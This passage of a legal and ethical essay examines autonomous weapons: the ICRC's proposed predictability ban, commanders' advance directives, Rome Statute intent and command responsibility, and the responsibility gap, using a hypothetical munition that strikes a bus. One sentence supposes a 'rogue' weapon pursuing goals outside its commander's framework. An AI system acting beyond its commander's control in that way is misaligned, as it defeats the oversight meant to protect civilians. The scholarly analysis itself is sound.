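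The ban on targeting people is based on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is about to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others only as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

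The ICRC recommends banning any weapon design whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, arguing that users would be firing without knowing what they would hit. It would also ban the use of a weapon in a particular setting if its user can't be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. An army might therefore be allowed to own a munition but not to launch it over a particular town.

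Earlier treaties limited weapons in similar ways. A 1907 convention required some naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition can detect and attack a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The CBU-105 has 40 submunitions, so it does not qualify.

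### How predictable is predictable enough

The proposed ban has no agreed threshold, so states could apply it to very different weapons. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, described machine learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Taken literally, that description would rule out even a frozen classifier that had passed 30,000 trials. The ICRC is more cautious in its 2026 paper. It objects most strongly to weapons that keep learning after activation and to complex swarms, but it relies on the word "sufficiently" and gives no figure.

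A ban on unpredictability alone could also favour the more dangerous of two weapons. Suppose one munition wrongly selected 500 of 10,000 civilian vehicles in trials, so its error rate is almost certainly close to 5 per cent. Another wrongly selected none of 30, so its error rate may be anywhere from zero to about 10 per cent. The ban could favour the first munition because its error rate is easier to predict, even though it may well make more mistakes.

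Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which UNIDIR published in 2020, separates three ideas that people confuse when they call a system "unpredictable". Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as it did in tests. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions in the field, and he held that every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree in this sense. Understandability depends on people's training as well as on the machine, and he argued that the level people need varies with the system, its use and the person concerned. In a 2021 follow-up, *Known Unknowns*, he argued that flawed or missing data would inevitably cause accidents whose details nobody could foresee.

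A frozen image classifier may have a well-measured error rate even though nobody can explain its individual mistakes. It is unclear whether the ICRC's proposed ban would cover such a classifier, because the recommendation uses the phrase "understood, predicted and explained" while the summary replaces "and" with "or". If states want to ban unexplainable weapons as well as unpredictable ones, the treaty should make that clear.

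Diplomats used similar language for a while. In a 2021 draft quoted by the ICRC, the chair of the UN experts asked reviewers for "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects and warned that self-learning could make the weapon less predictable. The experts dropped predictability from their report in September 2026, but A News reported that the ICRC renewed its call for a ban after that November's conference.

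The law of war already includes other standards with no numerical threshold. Civilian harm must not be "excessive", and precautions must be "feasible". Commanders and courts apply these words to particular attacks. A ban on a class of weapons is harder to apply in this way, because each government would largely decide for itself whether a weapon it wants is allowed, usually from secret test results.

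Another reply is that a single numerical threshold would be a mistake, because an error rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable for a gun fired over open sea but disastrous for a munition used over a town. The American directive similarly ties the required standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. States could still agree on how to set the threshold, for example by requiring a written statement of the operating conditions, the number of independent trials and the upper limit on the failure rate. Inspectors could then at least check whether a government had followed the procedure.

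Limits on area, time and number of strikes are easier to agree on because people can measure them, as the Convention on Cluster Munitions shows. They cannot replace the ban entirely, because a weapon with an unknown error rate could stay within a limit of two square kilometres and 20 minutes and still hit the wrong vehicle on most flights.

### Recording a commander's limits

A limit on a weapon's use works only if it is conveyed to the weapon and to the people responsible for it. In her chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" before sending out machines they may not be able to supervise. She models these on advance care directives, in which patients state the treatments they would refuse, in case they later can't decide for themselves. Devitt argues that where an autonomous weapon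 is justified, a directive should set out the justification and allow others to examine it, but she doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

Her list of contents has nine items. They cover the weapon's capabilities, the surroundings it may operate in, the authorised missions, the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the lines of responsibility, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records the weapon must keep. For a munition that hunts radars, the practical core might look like this, with invented figures:

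| Matter | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | One type of enemy radar, by its signal |
| Area and time | A marked box of 2 km², for 20 minutes |
| Strikes | No more than one |
| Test record | This software version, in dry weather, with a failure rate under 1% |
| Cancel the launch if | It is raining, or the last survey of the area is over an hour old |
| If the radio link fails | Hold fire and come down in a marked empty field |

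The commander would prepare the directive in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They could slow down a fast attack to examine each step, or speed up a long underwater patrol to bring its few important moments closer together. Devitt stresses that the commander needs all the relevant facts, just as a patient does. A commander who signs after seeing only the favourable test results has not made a properly informed decision.

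Devitt acknowledges a weakness of the medical model, which is that much research has failed to link advance care directives to better outcomes, partly because patients' conditions change in unplanned ways. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it won't later reject the agreement. This helps with the machine's behaviour, but the battlefield can still change as unexpectedly as a patient's illness.

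Human subordinates deal with such changes partly by considering what their commander wanted. In a 2026 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and three colleagues describe how many Western armies explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates work out how to achieve it. They conclude that several principles of this approach apply to machines only in some contexts. A directive for a munition therefore has to state many things that an order to an experienced officer could leave out, including what to do when none of its instructions fits.

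Signing a directive would also not end the commander's legal duties. The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues where cancelling is feasible. If a bus drives into the two-square-kilometre box after launch and the link still works, the officer watching has to consider calling the munition off, even though the directive permits the search to continue. The directive would still help an investigator by showing which test results and surveys the commander relied on at launch.

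## Judging what a commander could have foreseen

Suppose an officer sends a munition to search a road for rocket launchers, and it destroys a bus instead, killing 12 civilians. The officer did not want to hit a bus and did not know one would be on the road. An investigator has to find out what the officer could have foreseen from the information the officer had or could have obtained before the launch.

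It helps to ask four questions in this order. What did the commander know about the weapon? What should the commander have known? Was this kind of harm foreseeable, even if this instance was not? What could the commander have done about it? The question about prevention comes last because it would be unfair to blame a commander for failing to prevent a danger that no careful commander would have noticed.

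### The investigator's four questions

Evidence of what the commander knew may include a signed directive, training records, test summaries, reports of earlier mistakes and the weapon's own messages. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, imagine a cyber weapon that reports each target to its commander before attacking it. If it then attacks a civilian network, a court could infer that the commander knew, unless the reports were unintelligible or too long to read, or the attack followed within nanoseconds. For the bus, a clear picture on the officer's screen 30 seconds before impact would be strong evidence of knowledge, but a log entry that nobody had time to open would not.

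Buchan and Tsagourias hold that commanders cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not understand the technology. They have to learn what a weapon can and cannot do, and question its output. If it has mistaken a civilian object for a military one in an exercise, or a security company has published a defect in it, they should know that it could go wrong in the same way again. A commander may also be at fault for not installing an available update that recognises civilian objects better, although new versions have usually been tested less.

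*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, SIPRI, 2022) points out that nobody in an army can check everything. Users may assume that developers, testers and legal reviewers did their work in good faith. That assumption is compatible with a duty to ask questions if an officer may rely on a test report only until other information contradicts it. If the officer used the weapon in circumstances the legal review did not authorise, a prosecutor could cite that as evidence of what the officer knew or intended.

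Buchan and Tsagourias accept that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to know how a highly autonomous weapon will respond to every situation. But they add that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon without testing it, or in a place where its behaviour is impossible to control or predict reliably. So not knowing what the munition would do excuses the officer only if it was reasonable to launch it without knowing.

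Whether this kind of harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically the investigator describes it. An officer can always foresee that something may go wrong, but never that the munition will hit a particular bus at ten past two. A useful description names a risk that would have changed a careful officer's plan. For example, if tests had shown that the software confuses long vehicles with launchers in mist, the risk of hitting a long civilian vehicle in mist would have been a reason to wait for clear weather.

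Bo and colleagues distinguish between risks the user foresaw, risks the user missed but should have foreseen, and accidents nobody could have foreseen. No individual is criminally responsible for the last kind. Knowing that complex systems are bound to have accidents eventually, as Perrow argued, is also not enough to make an officer criminally responsible, because it doesn't tell the officer what to avoid on a given day.

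To judge what the commander could have done, the investigator can list the realistic alternatives, such as a smaller search area, a later launch, a different weapon or human approval of the strike. The International Criminal Court (ICC) considered a commander's practical limits in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges who acquitted him in 2018 took into account how far he had been from his troops.

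The duty to act can continue after launch. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who can no longer reach a cyber weapon on an enemy network may even have to warn the enemy about it. After a wrongful strike, the commander should withdraw that type of weapon until engineers have fixed it. International courts have generally not held new commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took over, but Buchan and Tsagourias think a new commander who learns of such a strike should also have to withdraw the weapon. This makes sense for software, because the fault remains in every copy after a change of command.

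### What the designer, tester and commander know

The munition's designer knows which images were used to train the software and which objects it tends to confuse, but usually doesn't know where an army will use the munition years later. The tester knows how often the software made mistakes on the test roads. The commander knows the actual road, the weather forecast and how urgently troops need the launcher destroyed, but may have seen only a one-page summary of the tests.

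Such a summary can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. An officer who read "error rate: 1 per cent" might expect one strike in 100 to go wrong, but in the earlier example of the town, 84 per cent of the flags from a classifier with that error rate were wrong.

Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that it can be easier to hold someone responsible when many people are involved, since only one of them needs to have known of the danger. He imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it cannot tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

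The example shows that someone may have had the information, but convicting that person would be harder than Heller suggests. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, a person who aids a crime must do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A programmer who kept quiet to meet a deadline had no such purpose. If the officer was innocent, it is also unclear whose crime the programmer assisted. Bo and colleagues also ask whether a developer's work is close enough in time and place to an armed conflict to count as part of a war crime.

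In other cases no single person knows enough. The designer of the munition may know that it confuses buses with launchers in mist, while the officer knows that mist is coming and that buses use the road. Neither can foresee a strike on a bus without the other's information. The investigator has to trace the warning from the designer's notes through the test report and the manual to the officer, and find out who failed to pass it on.

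### Article 30 and the meaning of intent

Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In its 2014 judgment against the militia leader Germain Katanga, the ICC interpreted these words as requiring virtual certainty. The accused must have found it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the result would not occur.

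Recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and taking it without good reason, is therefore not enough. Buchan and Tsagourias support this point by citing the court's 2012 judgment against Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader. According to Bo and colleagues, many scholars agree that Article 30 excludes recklessness, but debate continues about a related idea in continental European law, in which a person foresees a likely result and accepts it.

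The war crime closest to the bus case is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. As Jain notes, the *Katanga* judges held that "intentionally" adds nothing to Article 30 for this crime. He also points to a possible difficulty with "directing", which the *Ntaganda* judges defined as selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack. An officer who left the choice of vehicle to software could argue that they never selected the bus.

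Other courts may apply a lower standard. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and both the ICRC's commentary and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpret this as including recklessness. The same launch could therefore be a crime under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute. Some states also punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, the failure to notice a danger that a careful person would have noticed.

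Jain argues that intent and recklessness are closer in practice than in theory. Commanders rarely confess, so judges ask what the commander must have known and infer intent from circumstances, such as how indiscriminate the weapon was and whether the attackers took precautions. The accused can try to rebut the inference. Jain sees little reason to convict a soldier who is 100 per cent certain that civilians will die but not one who is 95 per cent certain. But he accepts that this approach covers only extreme cases, in which a reasonable commander could not have failed to realise that the weapon would attack civilians.

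### Article 28 and the weapon as subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make military commanders responsible even for crimes they did not know about. It covers crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. In an early ruling in the Bemba case, ICC judges read "should have known" as a duty to find out what one's troops are doing. The Yugoslavia tribunal required more, because the commander must already have had some information that warned of the crimes.

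Article 28 clearly applies when people use an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. If a crew deliberately sets the target profile to match buses, and their commander should have known and did nothing, the commander is responsible. In the bus example, however, the crew did nothing wrong and the mistake was in the software. The article could apply there only if the munition counted as the officer's subordinate.

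Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can be a commander's subordinate. They are writing about cyber weapons, but most of their reasoning also applies to munitions. Soldiers are subordinates, they say, because they act within a system of command and control, and so does an autonomous weapon. A commander can give it orders, monitor it, change its instructions, replace it and withdraw it. A weapon that attacks the wrong object has processed its information badly but is still carrying out its order, much like a soldier who misunderstands an order without disobeying it. Only a "rogue" weapon, pursuing a goal outside its commander's framework, would be beyond command.

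They also need to show that a weapon can commit a crime. Their first argument is that a weapon can have the required knowledge, because it detects its surroundings and its code specifies the consequences of its actions. This is unconvincing, since in that sense a thermostat would be aware of the temperature. They prefer a second argument, that "crime" in Article 28 means only the wrongful act, such as an attack on civilians, whatever the state of mind behind it. They give the example of a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may have an excuse, but a commander who could have prevented the killings and did not is still responsible. On their view, the commander answers for a failure of duty, whether or not the subordinate is guilty.

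Heller rejects the idea that weapons can be subordinates, as he says nearly all scholars do. Article 28 refers to crimes, and if nobody involved had the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, there was no crime to prevent or punish. Bo and colleagues note that the idea also conflicts with guiding principles that the UN experts on autonomous weapons had agreed. Under those principles, accountability cannot pass to machines, and people should not treat such weapons as human.

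The impaired soldier is the best example for Buchan and Tsagourias's argument, but he is still a person and a member of the forces. A court would have to extend Article 28 by analogy to cover a munition. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and they would probably be just as cautious about who can commit one. Buchan and Tsagourias also concede that Article 28 describes commanders as responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, although they prefer the Yugoslavia tribunal's emphasis on the commander's own failure.

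A commander is responsible only if they have effective control. In practice, this is harder to prove when an operator is less able to supervise a weapon or call it off. The theory therefore works best for closely supervised weapons, where investigators are also most likely to find evidence that a person is directly responsible. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that highly autonomous weapons seriously challenge their approach.

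### The bus under each test

To apply these rules to the bus, suppose that in trials under similar conditions, 1 per cent of the munition's strikes hit civilian vehicles. This false-alarm share is measured per strike, not per vehicle examined. The officer has read the figure, believes it, and launches one munition, which will certainly strike something.

The officer does not meet the test in Article 30, having neither meant to hit civilians nor thought that hitting them was virtually certain, since there was a 99 per cent chance of avoiding them. Recklessness would also be hard to prove unless the officer ignored an obviously safer alternative. If a court accepted that a weapon can be a subordinate, it would still have to decide whether the officer should have known that an unlawful strike was about to happen, and a 1 per cent risk alone would probably not be enough to show this.

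Suppose the known share is 40 per cent. The officer is taking a grave risk, but hitting a civilian vehicle is still less likely than not, which is far from virtual certainty. The officer may escape conviction under Article 30, although a court applying Protocol I could well find recklessness. A court that accepted the subordinate theory would probably also find the officer responsible under Article 28.

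| Test | 1% share | 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| Article 30: intent or virtual certainty | Not met | Probably not met |
| Protocol I, including recklessness | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Article 28, if a weapon can be a subordinate | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Article 28, if only people can be subordinates | Not met | Not met |

The prosecution would have one more argument at 40 per cent. Jain reports that the *Ntaganda* judges held that a lack of discrimination or precaution may turn an attack on a mixed group of civilian and military targets into an attack on civilians. A prosecutor could say that nobody launches such a munition over a busy road without accepting civilians as targets. The defence would reply that this treats recklessness as intent. The outcome might depend on whether the officer had a safer weapon and, if so, why the officer did not use it.

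The number of launches also matters. If the officer sends ten munitions with a 40 per cent share and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 per cent, which looks like virtual certainty. With a 1 per cent share, the chance is about 10 per cent for ten launches but 99.3 per cent for 500. It would be odd to call all 500 launches war crimes, because almost any weapon will kill civilians by mistake if an army uses it often enough. Judges would therefore have to decide which launches belong to the same attack before applying the test.

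Suppose instead that the officer sees the bus on a video link, has time to call off the munition and does nothing. The officer now knows what is about to happen, but the charge would rest on a failure to act. Bo and colleagues explain that it is disputed whether the Rome Statute covers such failures, because the states that negotiated it could not agree on a general rule about them. So an officer who watches the strike happen may have a defence that someone who knowingly launched the munition at the bus would not.

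A launch can also be unlawful without being a crime. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but Bo and colleagues note that failing to take them is not in itself a war crime. An investigator may therefore find that the officer broke the law by launching at 40 per cent, even if no prosecutor could secure a conviction.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 article *Killer Robots* that highly autonomous weapons would leave a gap in responsibility. He held that blaming the programmers would be unfair because they cannot predict what such a machine will do and may have warned its users about that. The more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would not be meaningful either, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because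 a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines with sophisticated artificial intelligence. As Heller points out, Sparrow regarded the autonomous weapons of the time as comparable to other long-range weapons. Sparrow's conclusion therefore does not directly cover a Harpy. It may cover a munition with a trained classifier, depending on how far the officer could foresee its mistakes.

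One reply is that responsibility lies in the decision to deploy the weapon. Nobody could have predicted the strike on this bus, but the officer could weigh a 40 per cent risk and chose to take it. McFarland's view that people control a weapon in advance through its software supports this reply. It answers the moral question well when the officer knew the risk or could easily have learned of it. It only partly answers the legal question, because the Rome Statute does not generally punish people for taking such risks. It also fails when the officer relied on a careful test report that turned out to be wrong.

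Jain would hold the warring party, usually a state, responsible in cases that criminal law cannot reach. He does not regard the lack of a criminal conviction as a failure to enforce the law, because punishing an individual may be the wrong response. The state can be responsible without anyone proving what a particular officer was thinking. Bo and colleagues add that it can be responsible for breaking any rule of the law of war, including by omission, and for the combined conduct of many people. State responsibility therefore suits the case in which a warning about mist got lost between the designer and the officer.

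Someone still has to show that the state broke a rule, and it is unclear when an unintended strike does. A government may also refuse to release the logs, and victims often have no court in which to sue a foreign state. State responsibility is a good way to compensate the bus passengers' families, but it may do little to deter a careless commander, because the officers who ignored the danger may suffer no consequences even if the state pays.

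Heller questions whether the gap is unique to machines. A soldier who fires on an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, however careless his mistake. The same is true of a bombardier whose bombs unexpectedly drift into a civilian area, or a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot just before dozens of civilians arrive there. Their commanders are not responsible for a war crime either, because their subordinates did not commit one. Heller concludes that critics have to show that autonomous weapons would cause more of these blameless deaths than soldiers do.

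This is a strong reply to the claim that someone must be criminally responsible for every death in war. It also answers the worry that investigators may be unable to identify which of many people was at fault. Heller cites a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment in the Naser Orić case, which held that prosecutors need not name the subordinate who committed a crime if they can show that the person belonged to a group under the commander's control.

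The comparison fits negligence less well. An army can question the soldier who fired on the ambulance, and in some countries can punish his carelessness even when it is not a war crime. When software misidentifies a bus as a launcher, no person made that mistake, so an investigator has to look for earlier carelessness in the design, the tests or the launch. Weapons that share software may also repeat an error that is nobody's fault many times before anyone recognises the pattern, whereas one soldier's misjudgement usually affects only what he shoots at. Heller is right that the frequency of such mistakes matters, but investigators should also ask how quickly the army would notice and correct them.

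### Shells and selection errors

The law allows artillery, although no crew can say exactly where a shell will land. Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes point this out, and it is a good reason not to demand exact prediction. But a shell's error differs from a munition's mistake in choosing a target in ways that affect what a commander can foresee.

Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, and their errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern equally in every direction. The chance that a shell lands more than r metres away is then

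0.5^((r/100)²)

This gives about 6 per cent for 200 metres, 0.2 per cent for 300 metres and 0.0015 per cent for 400 metres. Real shells scatter more along the line of fire than across it, but the danger still falls steeply with distance. If a school is 200 metres from the target, the commander can reduce the danger by moving the aim point away from the school or using a more accurate gun.

The munition can mistakenly select an object far from any intended target. If it is searching 100 square kilometres, a bus six kilometres from the nearest launcher may be in more danger than a lorry parked beside one, because the bus looks more like a launcher. The commander therefore cannot tell from a map of the launchers where mistakes are likely.

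The two kinds of error become more alike when the search area is small. If the munition can strike only within two square kilometres, the commander can check everything inside that boundary, much as a gunner checks the ground around an aim point. But the danger does not decrease gradually towards the edge, so a bus just inside the boundary may be as likely to be hit as one in the middle.

Artillery can also hit the wrong object far from its target, as when a crew enters the wrong coordinates and shells a village ten kilometres away. An investigator can usually trace such a mistake to a person who mistyped or misheard a number. A classifier's mistake may not come from a single slip like this, although someone may have been careless in choosing the training images or approving the search.

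The difference also affects what investigators can infer from a strike. In February 1994 a shell hit the Markale market in Sarajevo. As Jain recounts, the Yugoslavia tribunal found that the shell came from territory held by a Bosnian Serb army corps and was aimed at the market. Since there were no military targets nearby, the judges concluded that the attack on civilians was intentional or reckless. They could infer this because a shell normally lands near its aim point.

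A searching munition's point of impact is much weaker evidence of what its users intended. If it hits a bus with nothing military nearby, the cause may be an innocent software error, or the commander may have set the target profile so loosely that it was bound to match buses. Bo and colleagues warn that people could use autonomous weapons to hide their intentions in this way. Investigators therefore need to examine the threshold, search area and target profile as well as the crater, and compare those settings with the ones used on other flights.

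### The lack of prosecutions

No court is publicly known to have convicted anyone of a war crime because an autonomous weapon selected the wrong target. Heller, Jain, and Buchan and Tsagourias use judgments about crimes by human troops with ordinary weapons, such as those against Katanga, Ntaganda and Galić. Galić was the general whose corps the tribunal linked to the Markale shell. With no closer precedent, nobody can be sure how a court would decide the case of the bus. The American inquiry that cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado offers little guidance, because it was a military investigation and people had approved the launch.

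The lack of convictions does not show that the law cannot deal with these weapons, because few autonomous weapons have attacked in places full of civilians, and outsiders often cannot find out whether a person or the software chose the target. The ICC also concentrates on the gravest cases, especially crimes that are part of a plan or committed on a large scale. Jain thinks this makes the gap less important at that court, because anyone it tries is likely to have behaved so badly that judges can infer intent. The ICC's focus also means that a single mistaken strike on a bus would probably go to a military inquiry or a national court, if it were heard at all.

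Such cases may become easier to investigate if weapons keep good records. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could help trace a strike to the people behind it, though opaque software may make the cause of the strike harder to explain. For the bus, a useful log would include the software version, the scores of every vehicle the munition considered, the officer's settings and any warning shown on the screen. It could show that the officer saw a warning, but not whether the officer understood it.
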